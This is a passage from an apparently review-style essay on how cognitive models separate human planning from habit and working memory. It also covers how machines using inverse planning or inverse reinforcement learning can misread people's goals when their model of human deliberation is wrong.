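A player who plans can look habitual if she treats rare transitions as glitches and learns only a fifth as much from what follows them. After a win with the usual transition, she repeats her first choice 62% of the time, like any planner. After a win with a rare transition, the other symbol looks better by only 0.02, so she repeats her choice 48% of the time. After losses, she repeats it 38% of the time with the usual transition and 52% with a rare one. If the analysis gives both kinds of transition equal weight, she repeats her choice after 55% of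 wins and 45% of losses. That difference is the standard sign of habit, although she never repeated a choice simply because a win had followed it.

The result didn't hold when other researchers gave the magic-carpet story to a larger group of 59 people. Their choices again showed the blend, even after the researchers excluded anyone who had failed a comprehension question. Habit also seemed somewhat stronger in a second group, who always saw each option in the same place on the screen. A habit of pressing a particular key can form more easily when the key doesn't change, so some of the habit in these tasks is probably real. But Feher da Silva and Hare have shown that the usual analysis can't separate habit from confusion.

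### Rules that pass for planning

The opposite error is also possible. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated a simpler version of the task with one option for each colour. The usual transition happened 80% of the time. One colour was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped occasionally.

In this version, even a plain model-free player can look like a planner. Suppose pink is currently the good colour and she has learned to prefer A. She will often reach pink and win, and when she lands on blue by chance she will often lose. She tends to repeat A in both cases because she already preferred it. In an analysis that compares each round only with the next one, this existing preference looks like a response to the transition. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a known correction, which accounts for whether the first choice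 was the right one at the time, removes this error.

The correction doesn't detect a more sophisticated kind of habit. One of their simulated players learned from rewards what to do after each possible result, such as "after a win on blue, choose B". When this player picks A, lands on blue and wins, it switches to B, exactly as a planner would. But it has learned only that choosing B after a win on blue tends to be rewarded, not that B usually leads to blue. Another simulated player estimated which colour was currently better and had a fixed response to each estimate. It also behaved very similarly to a planner.

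Akam and colleagues suggest that such rules could partly explain why apparent planning becomes automatic with practice, as it did for Economides and colleagues' players. In that case, the players who coped well with remembering numbers may have stopped looking ahead. But a person could also arrive at the same rule by thinking about the task for a minute, then apply it for the rest of the session. Her w would be high either way, so it could not show whether she learned the rule from reasoning or from reward.

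Players of the original task also had little reason to plan. In the simulations, a planner won 55.7% of rounds and a model-free player 55.8%, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random in both stages. In the simpler version, planning raised the win rate from 59.4% to 64.9%. A low w in the original task might therefore come from people who could have planned but didn't because it wouldn't have helped, much like a guessing-game player who sees no benefit in another step of reasoning.

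### With and without instruction

Most people who play the two-stage task are first told how it works, but Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, told players almost nothing. Their task used circles that lit up on a screen and was close to the simpler version that Akam and colleagues had simulated. People played three sessions of 300 rounds, and some then heard an explanation of the task before a fourth.

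In the first session, the choices of 67 healthy volunteers showed a clear effect of reward but no reliable sign of planning. By the third session, the researchers could detect planning in only ten of them. Slowing the game down didn't help much, since only three of 20 people who played a slower version were planning by then.

Among the volunteers who had not been planning, 21 of the 41 who heard the explanation began to plan in the fourth session, compared with one of the 16 who didn't. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* reports a similar difficulty in a different task. When people knew that their first choice affected what came next, but not which feature of it mattered, only nine of 21 showed a model-based influence.

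These findings fit Feher da Silva and Hare's view that instructions matter, but not their suspicion that apparent habit is mostly planning based on false beliefs about the task. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues built three simulated planners with such beliefs, and all three fitted the choices worse than the traditional models did. People could hold many other false beliefs, so this doesn't rule out the suspicion, but the players' reaction times also count against it. Even in the first session, they pressed the second key 0.40 seconds after a usual transition and 0.51 seconds after a rare one. They had learned enough about where each choice led to prepare their next key press, but they didn't use that knowledge when choosing.

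A similar doubt applies to the 21 people who began to plan. Once they understood the task, they could have worked out a rule such as "after a win on the left, press up" and followed it from then on. The explanation clearly changed their choices, but that doesn't show they looked ahead in every round.

So w depends on what people know as well as on how much they reason. A walker who doesn't know where the paths lead can't plan a route to the lake, however hard she thinks. If she repeats the turn that worked well yesterday, a fitted model will classify this as habit, even if she thought at length and decided that she had nothing better to go on.

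### Working memory and a simpler habit

The formula for w assumes that whatever isn't planning is learning from reward. In the standard account, a person stores a value for each option and adjusts it a little after every outcome:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.1, a win raises a value from 0.5 to 0.55. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested whether people still appear to learn this way when the model also includes working memory. The seven datasets covered 594 people in total, including children, older adults and patients with schizophrenia.

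In the basic task, people saw pictures one at a time and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. A block had between two and six pictures, and each picture came up at least ten times. After every key press, the screen showed whether it was correct. People were close to perfect almost immediately with two pictures but improved gradually with six, as they would if they were slowly adjusting values.

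Their mistakes did not fit that explanation. Each picture had two wrong keys, so Collins could check which mistakes people repeated. If someone has pressed one wrong key for the triangle three times and the other only once, learning from reward should make her less likely to press the first than the second. People did avoid their more frequent mistakes when there were few pictures, but with six pictures this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that had blocks of that size. Late in large blocks, people in two datasets were more likely to press the wrong key they had already pressed more often. Adding random noise to a reward-learning model could not explain this, because enough noise to produce the pattern would also have made people much worse at the task.

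The model that fitted best combines working memory with a habit. Working memory records each result immediately, including which keys were wrong, but it can hold only a few pictures and fades quickly. The habit links a picture to whichever key the person pressed. It grows just as much after "incorrect" as after "correct", so it keeps no estimate of reward. This model fitted better than working memory plus reward learning, including in a version with 34 people where the feedback was sometimes misleading, which should have made slow reward learning more useful.

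A habit that ignores outcomes can't learn the right key by itself, but combined with working memory it can look like a process that does. Suppose someone has pressed two keys once each for the triangle, first the wrong one and then the right one. After that, she remembers the right key half the time. The rest of the time she presses a key out of habit, with a probability proportional to how often she has pressed it before. Her habit favors neither key at first, but remembering the right key makes her press it more often, which strengthens her habit of pressing it. Once she has seen the triangle ten times in total, habit alone would lead her to press the right key about 77% of the time on average. Without memory, the average would have stayed at 50%.

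A modeller who looked only at her choices would see her preference for the rewarded key grow slowly, and would naturally fit a learning rate to it. Collins found the same effect in simulations of a choice between two options. Researchers would also find it hardest to notice the difference in these simple choices, because with only one wrong option they can't check which of several mistakes a person repeats.

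Collins leaves open the possibility that people sometimes learn values from reward. A model with all three processes fitted worse than the best two-process model but could also reproduce the pattern of mistakes, and reward learning might matter more in other tasks. Many brain studies have also found signals in the striatum that look like the difference between expected and actual reward, which is another reason to be cautious about ruling out reward learning.

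Remembering that the second key goes with the triangle takes effort and uses the same small memory store that deliberation depends on, but it isn't reasoning, because the person hasn't compared options or worked out any consequences. Collins's results therefore support only part of the criticism that models attribute to habit what people did by thinking. They suggest that modellers have attributed to slow learning some of what people achieved by keeping facts in mind. The learning that remains once working memory is accounted for is even less thoughtful than reward learning, because it strengthens mistakes as readily as successes.

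### How much a richer memory adds

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues measured how much the standard account misses. They analysed about 618,000 choices by 862 people, who repeatedly pressed one of four keys and received between 1 and 100 points. The points available for each key drifted over time. They began with the best classic model they could find, which keeps a running value for each key and tends to repeat choices. They then replaced parts of it with small neural networks, loosening one restriction at a time, and tested each version on data from people left out of the fitting.

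| Model | What it can use | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best classic model | A running value for each key, and the last choice | 60.6% |
| Flexible learning rule | The same information, combined by any formula | 60.8% |
| Context | Also what it has learned about the other keys | 65.4% |
| Rich memory | A learned summary of past rewards, and another of past choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | Everything, in any combination | 68.3% |

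Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The classic model therefore achieved about 82% of the best network's improvement over chance, and missed roughly one choice in thirteen that the network could predict. Making the learning formula more flexible hardly helped. The gains came from letting the model consider the other keys and remember more of the past.

Some of the behavior the classic model missed looks like reasoning. People were more likely to stay with a key whose payout had just risen than with one whose payout had just fallen, as if they expected the trend to continue. For example, a key that paid 40 points and then 60 was more attractive than one that paid 80 and then 60, although the second has the higher average. People also pressed the same key for long stretches, then sometimes tried all four in turn, which is a sensible way to check whether a better one has appeared. In a model without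 memory of these sequences, much of this checking would have to count as noise.

Neither pattern proves that people deliberated. Someone could feel drawn to a rising payout without forming any expectation, and running a finger along four keys can become a habit. The rich memory in Eckstein and colleagues' model is a set of numbers summarising past rewards and choices, and the model has no step that compares plans. One of these numbers also predicted response times, which the researchers had not used to train the model, so the memory does contain some information about how people were choosing. But response times can also vary when the process is automatic.

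*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* gives a simpler description of the same kind of task. Its method produces models as readable programs. In the program for human choices, the latest payout can completely replace the old value of the chosen key. This rule worked as well as the gradual adjustment that the program first seemed to make. The values of the other three keys drift towards an average of recent payouts.

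Oddly, this predicts that if a key just gave 70 points, that reward makes a person more likely to press it again, but the key's earlier rewards make her more likely to switch. Those earlier rewards no longer count towards the key's own value, and they have raised the values of the other keys. Someone who simply remembered the last reward would also replace the old number with the new one, so this result agrees with Collins that working memory is important. It also leaves the same gap, because remembering the last reward is not reasoning about the next one.

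### Accurate predictions from a language model

Eckstein and colleagues could examine how their model worked because they had built it from parts with known functions. Centaur, the language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025, has no such parts. Most earlier models of choices between gambles take payoffs and probabilities as numbers, but a language model can read the same task description that participants read, so one system can cover many kinds of experiment. Centaur's success shows that traditional models miss a great deal of regularity in people's choices.

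That doesn't show how much of the regularity comes from reasoning. If Centaur correctly predicts that a player will switch to B after a rare win, the player might have worked out where B leads, followed a learned rule, or been about to switch anyway. Liu and Ding's tests with altered instructions give a reason to suspect one of the last two. Centaur's defenders can reasonably reply that an accurate model is useful as a benchmark, as the unrestricted network was for Eckstein and colleagues. But a benchmark measures how much other models miss without identifying what they miss.

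One response is to have a language model explain people's choices in words. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) aims to train models to produce verbal theories of human behaviour along with their predictions. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that it is too early to say that language models explain decisions. A fluent explanation may not give the real reason for a choice, even when people are explaining their own.

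### What people's own words add

Another approach is to give the model what people said about their choices. Newell and Simon compared think-aloud transcripts with their programs by hand, which was slow. Language models can now read thousands of transcripts. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) collected transcripts from 640 people and converted them into graphs of each person's search for a solution.

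Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, asked 86 people to make 20 choices between lotteries and, after each one, to write how and why they had made it. In one problem, the options were a 0.1% chance of €6,000 and a 0.2% chance of €3,000, which are worth the same on average. Someone who goes by the largest prize takes the first, and someone who goes by the chance of winning takes the second. The researchers listed 47 such reasons, and a language model judged which of them each report contained. Each reason also had a formula for working out which lottery it favoured. In 95% of cases, the reasons in a report, taken together, favoured the lottery the person had chosen.

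This figure gives little evidence about what caused the choices, because people wrote their reports afterwards. A person who made up a justification would also pick a reason that favoured her choice, as people do in choice-blindness experiments. A harder test is to predict choices without a report on the choice itself, using only what is known about how often people use each reason. In this test, the reasons predicted choices about as well as prospect theory, a standard model in which people weigh gains, losses and probabilities in distorted ways.

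The written reasons brought little or no gain in accuracy over a good conventional model. Fuławka and colleagues argue that the value of the written reasons is in explanation, because they gave a simpler account of how people chose than reasons inferred from choices alone. People's reasons also depended more on the problem than on who they were. If that is true more generally, a model that assumes each person has one fixed way of choosing will miss changes in reasoning from one problem to the next.

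Transcripts of people thinking aloud as they choose should be less affected by reasons invented afterwards. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* (Xie, Xiong and Wilson, 2025) analysed 44,038 such transcripts, each paired with a choice between gambles. A language model that read the transcripts predicted the choices better than both classic cognitive models and neural networks. This is a stronger result than matching prospect theory, but some of the accuracy could come from remarks that state the choice, such as "I'll take the safe one". A test of the role of reasoning would need to predict each choice from only the part of the transcript before the speaker settles on an answer.

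In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used transcripts to choose between models instead. Each of 72 people made 19 choices between gambles while thinking aloud. A language model then wrote possible models of each person as short programs, tested them, and tried to improve on the best. It was given only the person's choices in one condition, and both the choices and the transcripts in the other. The researchers held out ten choices to score the programs.

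With the transcripts, the best program fitted these ten choices better for 43 of the 72 people (59.7%). The average improvement was unlikely to be due to chance, but for the other 29 people the fit was the same or worse. Xie and colleagues measured the improvement with a statistical score of fit, which doesn't convert directly into a number of extra choices predicted.

The transcripts had a larger effect on the kind of model. For 50 people (69.4%), the best program belonged to a different family when the language model had seen what they said. Often it changed from a program that compares the two gambles directly to one that first combines the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble. Xie and colleagues conclude that transcripts can identify mechanisms that choices alone can't. That may be so, but some of these changes may come from the search rather than the transcripts. With so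 few choices per person, two searches using the same data could also end in different families, and the study doesn't report how often that happens.

Experiments that change how people decide give better evidence that transcripts follow the process. *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* describes two experiments in which people thought aloud while choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Language models rated whether each person was evaluating one option at a time or comparing the options on one attribute at a time, such as the delay. When people chose freely, the ratings captured differences between them that also appeared in models fitted to their choices. When the researchers told people which strategy to use, the ratings reflected the change. However, people may have talked as the instructions suggested without fully choosing that way.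 Recording eye movements would help check this, because someone who compares the delays should look back and forth between them.

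## What goes wrong when a machine infers intent with the wrong picture of deliberation?

A machine that helps people usually has to work from their actions rather than from transcripts or eye movements. A phone records the streets its owner took, and a kitchen robot films someone opening cupboards. To infer what the person is trying to do, the machine needs some model of how people turn goals into actions. If that model is wrong about how people think, the machine can infer the wrong goal from an accurate record of behaviour.

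### Running a planner in reverse

In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people understand each other by inverse planning. An observer considers each goal a person might have, works out what someone with that goal would do, and uses Bayes' rule to favour the goals that make the observed actions likely. Baker and colleagues showed people animations of an agent moving through a simple maze and asked which of several objects it was heading for. Their models matched people's answers closely, especially one in which the agent could change its goal on the way.

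Inverse reinforcement learning works on the same principle, but it usually produces a reward function, which gives a number for how much the person values each situation or action. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish two reasons for using it. One is to copy behavior, as when an engineer wants a robot to drive like an expert, and any reward function that makes the robot drive well will do. The other is to learn what the driver cares about, which requires the reward function itself to be accurate.

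Both methods usually assume that people choose perfectly or follow the Boltzmann choice rule. Either way, the person in the model knows the true value of every action, however many steps it would take to work out. The Boltzmann rule only adds noise to the final choice, so it can't represent someone who stopped planning too early.

### Two kinds of walker

In the fork example, an observer who assumed a Boltzmann chooser with a β of 2 was 88% sure that a walker who turned left wanted the lake. Suppose instead that half of walkers plan this way, and the other half plan shallowly and go left whatever their goal, perhaps because the left path looks wider. The lake and the village are still equally likely goals.

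| Walker | Goes left if she wants the lake | Goes left if she wants the village |
|---|---|---|
| Plans deeply | 88% | 12% |
| Plans shallowly | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 94% | 56% |

The probability that a walker who turns left wants the lake is now 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.56), or 63%. Two-thirds of the people who turn left are shallow planners, and their turn is no evidence of where they want to go.

An observer who still says 88% would do better to infer nothing. A standard penalty for such judgements is −ln(p), where p is the probability the observer gave to the true goal, so confident mistakes are penalized most. Averaged over left and right turns, the penalty is 0.75 for the observer who ignores shallow planning, 0.69 for one who stays at 50% whatever the walker does, and 0.59 for one who uses the correct mixture.

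*Human irrationality*, by Chan, Critch and Dragan, reports the same problem in simulations that used this score. A machine that treated a systematically biased person as a noisy optimizer could do worse than one that kept its initial beliefs. But a machine that modeled the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, did better than one that assumed noisy optimization.

The simulations also showed that biased behaviour can be more informative than perfect planning. In one example, a driver who plans well ahead merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes going fast. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't. A machine that knows the driver is short-sighted can therefore infer whether she likes speed, which it couldn't infer from the better planner's driving.

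### How a failed plan looks like a different goal

Shallow planning can also make the evidence favor the wrong goal. Suppose the left path passes a bench and ends at a locked gate in front of the lake, and the key is in the village, on the right path. A walker who wants to swim should go right first to fetch the key, while one who wants to sit on the bench should go left. As before, the better path is worth 1 more than the other, and β is 2. If the bench and the lake are equally likely goals, an observer who sees her turn left will be 88% sure that she wants the bench.

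She may have forgotten the key. If 60% of swimmers forget it, and those who forget turn left 88% of the time, then 58% of all swimmers turn left. The probability that she wants to swim is 40%, compared with 12% under the noisy-optimizer model. A helpful machine using the 40% estimate might remind her about the key, while one using the 12% estimate would let her walk to a locked gate.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues tested a similar case on people in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2021). An agent moves through a maze to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one animation, the agent uses its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door,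 although they could see that it would fail. At that moment, the Boltzmann model lowered the probability that the agent wanted the red gem and raised the probability that it wanted the yellow one, because yellow was now the only gem it could reach without a key.

### Modelling a limited search

One remedy is to build the limits into the model of planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who searches ahead for a random length, picks a promising position, carries out the plan that leads there, and then searches again. With the settings used in most tests, she considers about 38 positions on average before acting. She also ranks positions imperfectly, so she sometimes explores a poor one.

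The program infers a goal by keeping a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When the agent acts, the program gives more weight to guesses that predicted the action. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it. This takes much less computing than a Boltzmann model, which has to work out the value of every position for every possible goal before it can interpret the agent's first step.

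In a pilot study, eight people watched ten animations of the gem maze, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans. The program's inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. In one animation, the agent set off, then turned back for a second key. People quickly concluded that it wanted the blue gem, but the Boltzmann model kept rating the yellow gem as more likely, because it treats undoing a step as fairly likely noise.

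The results for accuracy are more mixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran the methods on four tasks and recorded how often each ranked the true goal first once it had seen three-quarters of the actions:

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, shown the routes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
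| Network attacks | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

In most of these tasks, there were too many positions for the Boltzmann model to finish its calculations, which helps explain its poor results in the middle column. For the last column, the researchers let it concentrate on positions that the agent would visit, although no machine would have that information in advance. It then did slightly better than the limited planner in all four tasks at this stage, but in the gem maze it was far behind after the first quarter of the actions (44% against 74%). The case for modelling limited search therefore rests more on speed, early inference and agreement with people than on final accuracy.

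The planner that the program assumed also generated most of the inefficient routes in those tests. On routes from five people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report 79% accuracy in the gem maze and 73% in the spelling task, so the method still works when the assumed planner differs somewhat from the real one.

### Slips and confused goals

A person can also plan well and still do the wrong thing, or plan for slightly the wrong goal. Alanqary and colleagues modeled both kinds of error by giving their simulated agent, at each step, a small chance of taking an unplanned action and a small chance of temporarily swapping its goal for a similar one. In their spelling task, an agent that wants to stack blocks into "cower" may build "cwoer" first and then correct it. Once all the letters were in the stack, people could tell the word was "cower", but the Boltzmann model assigned equal probability to "cower"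 and "power" until the agent fixed the spelling.

Across 16 animations in each task, the full model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.88 in the gem maze (18 people) and 0.89 in the spelling task (27 people). The researchers chose each model's settings separately for every animation to best fit people's judgements, so these figures don't show how well the models would predict judgements of a new animation.

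In the gem maze, models that allowed only for slips did much worse when the agent had planned badly, and a model that allowed only for bad planning did much worse when the agent had slipped. But the Boltzmann model did well on planning mistakes in the spelling task, where the agent had to undo only one or two moves. A detour that short can be treated as noise, unlike a walk to a locked gate.

These methods also start with a list of goals. In everyday life there is no list, and an observer who never thinks of the right goal can't infer it. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), 100 people watched someone stack lettered blocks and typed any English words they thought the person might be spelling. In one example, the blocks already spell "ink", which suggests "pink". Then the person puts a "t" on top of the "p". Someone spelling "pink" would not cover the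 letter she needed next, so "pink" becomes unlikely.

The model that best matched people's guesses combined the two steps: it generated words that completed the letters so far, then used inverse planning to discard those that would have made the stacking foolish. It matched them best when it started from only two new guesses at a time. Its advantage was small. Its average overlap with people's guesses was 0.33 to 0.36, against 0.31 for a model that considered every possible word. Still, the study suggests that people who infer goals also save themselves effort.

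### Inferring how much someone thinks

All of these planners search to a depth that varies randomly around settings the researchers chose. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer both the depth and the goal from behaviour. They describe someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when it is easy to find. In a maze where finding it takes a harder search, she goes to the blue one, although the route to the orange star is no longer than before. The Boltzmann rule can't explain the change, because each route has the same value in both mazes. Her choice makes sense if she can search only a few steps ahead, and a machine with this information could help her just by telling her to go right at the start.

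The method assumes that a person reasons by a procedure that improves its answer step by step and can stop at any time, such as a search that looks one move further ahead on each round. It calculates what the person would do after each round and estimates which stopping points best explain her choices. Because each round builds on the last, testing every stopping point up to round 20 takes barely longer than testing round 20 alone.

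The researchers tested the method in mazes on five simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead. It predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and recovered their search depths almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model's fitted β was about the same for all five agents, so it did not reflect how far each one searched. The test conditions were ideal, because the researchers had built the agents to search exactly as the method assumes.

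With people, the gains in accuracy nearly disappeared. In a language game, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. If two of the colours were shades of purple, a speaker who reasoned about the listener might call one of them "blue" to avoid confusion. Jacob and colleagues tried to infer the intended colour from the description. When they estimated budgets separately for players of different skill, their method was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version and 83.3% for a model with no reasoning about the listener. When they estimated budgets by difficulty, the Boltzmann version did better, at 83.5% to 82.7%. In chess, their method correctly predicted 44.2% of moves, and the best alternative 43.8%.

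The inferred budgets were more informative. In the language game, the weakest players seemed to speak only literally, while stronger players sometimes took the listener into account. In chess, the estimated search grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating, and the time allowed. An inferred budget could help a machine decide how to assist someone even when it barely improves the machine's prediction of what she will do. For example, a chess teacher would want to know that a pupil is looking one move ahead, though checking the pupil's rating might be just as useful.

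### Reading pauses

A machine can also use the timing of people's actions as evidence about how they think. Suppose deep planners pause for a long time at the fork on 80% of occasions, and shallow planners on 20%. Among people who turn left, shallow planners outnumber deep ones two to one. Among those who turn left after a long pause, deep planners outnumber shallow ones two to one, and the probability that a walker wants the lake rises from 63% to 75%. Among those who turn left after a short pause, shallow planners outnumber deep ones eight to one, and the probability falls to 54%.

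People make similar inferences about one another. In *A Rational Model of People's Inferences about Others' Preferences Based on Response Times*, Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021) asked participants to estimate how much someone liked an option from how long that person took to choose it, and modelled these estimates by running an evidence accumulation model in reverse. Participants inferred a stronger preference from a faster choice, and used these inferences to predict the person's choice from a new pair. They also allowed for whether the person was cautious or careless.

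That allowance can change whose preference seems stronger. In the accumulation model from earlier, with noise of 1, a careful walker with thresholds at ±2 takes 1.93 time units on average if her preference is strong (a drift of 1) and 3.70 if it is weak (a drift of 0.25). A careless walker with thresholds at ±1 and the same weak preference takes 0.98 on average. An observer who didn't know which of them was careful would think the careless walker had the stronger preference because she decided faster.

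A long pause makes the observer at the fork more certain of the walker's goal, but in Gates and colleagues' experiments it was a sign of a weak preference. Both can be true because the walker may be working out where the paths lead or choosing between two places she likes equally. A machine that infers intent from pauses needs to distinguish between these causes. Marlene Berke and Julian Jara-Ettinger proposed a method called inverse reasoning, in which an observer tries to infer the thinking itself, assuming that people put effort into thinking when they expect it to be worthwhile. A long stop at an easy fork would then suggest that the walker is thinking about something other than the route.

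Chenyuan Zhang, Charles Kemp and Nir Lipovetzky applied the idea to machines in *Goal Recognition with Timing Information* (2023). After confirming in an experiment that people use timing to infer goals, they built a program that does the same using a model of how long planning takes. They found that timing can help substantially when the observer has seen only a few actions, which is also when a machine's help would be most useful. Once someone has walked most of the way to the lake, her pause at the fork adds little information about where she is going.

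### Goals and mistakes that fit equally well

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's preferences, so more data and better models won't necessarily solve the problem. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and many different pairs of reward function and planner could have produced them.

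Suppose a walker turns left every day. Three explanations fit perfectly:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The lake | She takes the path she likes best |
| The village | She takes the path she likes least |
| Nothing in particular | She goes left by a fixed rule |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because for any behaviour and any goals, some planner would produce that behaviour from those goals. If she goes right when it rains, the first explanation becomes that she prefers the village in wet weather. The second becomes that she prefers the lake in wet weather and again does the opposite of what she wants. The third gains a clause about rain.

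When theories fit equally well, scientists normally prefer the simpler one, and the paper's main contribution is to show that this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A programmer can turn the first explanation into the second just by reversing the signs of the walker's wants and of her choosing, which adds almost nothing to the length. The third needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation must contain in some form.

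The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to include how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. In a well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer but do not prove it. They prove only that the strange explanations are simple, assuming a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

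A machine that can't tell whether the walker wants the lake or hates it may, with complete confidence, take her to the place she likes least. Some other ambiguities are harmless. If the machine can't tell whether she values the lake at 1 and the village at 0, or the lake at 11 and the village at 10, it will still take her to the lake, because she prefers it either way.

Still, people routinely infer one another's goals, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour, and that a machine needs some too. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable way to pursue a goal. The assumptions may not need to be strong. If the machine assumes only that people get what they want more often than they would by choosing at random, it can reject the explanation that the walker always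 takes the path she likes least. To reject the explanation that she wants nothing, it could assume that people who go to some trouble usually have a reason.

The machine could also ask the walker what she wants, but her answer helps only if the machine assumes that people's statements are usually connected to their goals. Talking is behaviour too, and a walker who always does the opposite of what she wants might also say the opposite of what she means. Morris and colleagues found that people's reports matched their choices of homes. This supports such an assumption but does not remove the need for one, because the researchers themselves assumed that someone who keeps choosing large homes values size.

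So the proof rules out a machine that starts with no assumptions about people, which few engineers would want to build. It is less of an obstacle to a machine that starts with ordinary assumptions about people and corrects them as it learns. That machine's problem is that its starting assumptions will be slightly wrong.

### How much harm small errors do

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a nearly correct model of a person can, in the worst case, lead a machine to infer a badly wrong reward function. This can happen when actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal, even if the person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation.

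To construct this person, they changed her behaviour at precisely the actions the machine happened to observe. Real people have no way of arranging that, so Hong and colleagues looked for conditions that would exclude it. They found one that concerns how the probability of an action depends on the reward. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla popular again. Under this condition,

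average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average mismatch between model and person

where c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to changes in the reward. If better psychology halves the mismatch, the largest possible average error also halves.

Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. But in their simulations, which included people who underestimated chance, were short-sighted or were still learning a task, small mismatches between the machine's model and the person produced only small errors in the inferred intent. They also recorded ten people trying to land a spacecraft on a pad in a game. Players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A machine that assumes they are experts might infer that they were aiming for a pad closer to the middle. As the researchers blended more of the players'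 real behaviour into the machine's model, its estimate of the pad's location steadily improved.

Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models can't guarantee a good inference if the machine is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or what each action leads to. However small the error about discounting, the inferred reward function can rank a person's options very differently from the true one.

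For example, a woman can have $90 today or $100 tomorrow, and values money tomorrow at 0.91 of money today. Waiting is worth 91 to her, so she prefers it by 1. The machine assumes a discount of 0.89 and must also infer what the options are worth to her. One possibility it considers is that she is choosing between losing $90 today and losing $100 tomorrow. Waiting would then cost her 89 instead of 90, so it would again be better by 1. A Boltzmann chooser would behave identically in both cases, so the machine can't distinguish them. But if it adopted the second account and someone corrected its discount to 0.91, it would calculate that waiting costs her 91 and advise her to take the $90 today.

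Anyone who knows that people like receiving money would dismiss the second account at once. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid their result, as long as the true one isn't excluded. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a later, longer paper from 2024, concludes that the problem should affect most models of behaviour, and that these models can't guarantee even the weaker result of identifying which plans are best for the person.

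If a person really follows the Boltzmann rule and the machine has only her β wrong, it will misjudge how strongly she feels but still rank her options correctly. At the fork, the observer would be too sure or not sure enough that the walker wants the lake, but would still consider the lake more likely than the village.

Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the distance between the true and inferred values. If someone values the lake at 0.01 and the village at 0, and the machine infers the reverse, the error is tiny by this measure, but the machine will take her to the wrong place. The criticism is fair, but a measure that considers only rankings would treat this mistake as severe, even though she would hardly mind it.

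The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify one reward function, and in their tests the machine had only one unknown to infer, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and look for the worst one. A machine can probably tolerate a slightly wrong model of someone's thinking if it already knows roughly what she might want, but a machine that has to infer her values from nothing lacks that knowledge to protect it. In the fork example, the machine's model was also more than slightly wrong, because it overlooked shallow planning.

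### Language models that expect people to be rational

Many machines that now interpret what people want are language models. Nobody has written a planner into them, so their assumptions about human thinking come from training. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions in five models from 2024, using 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles.

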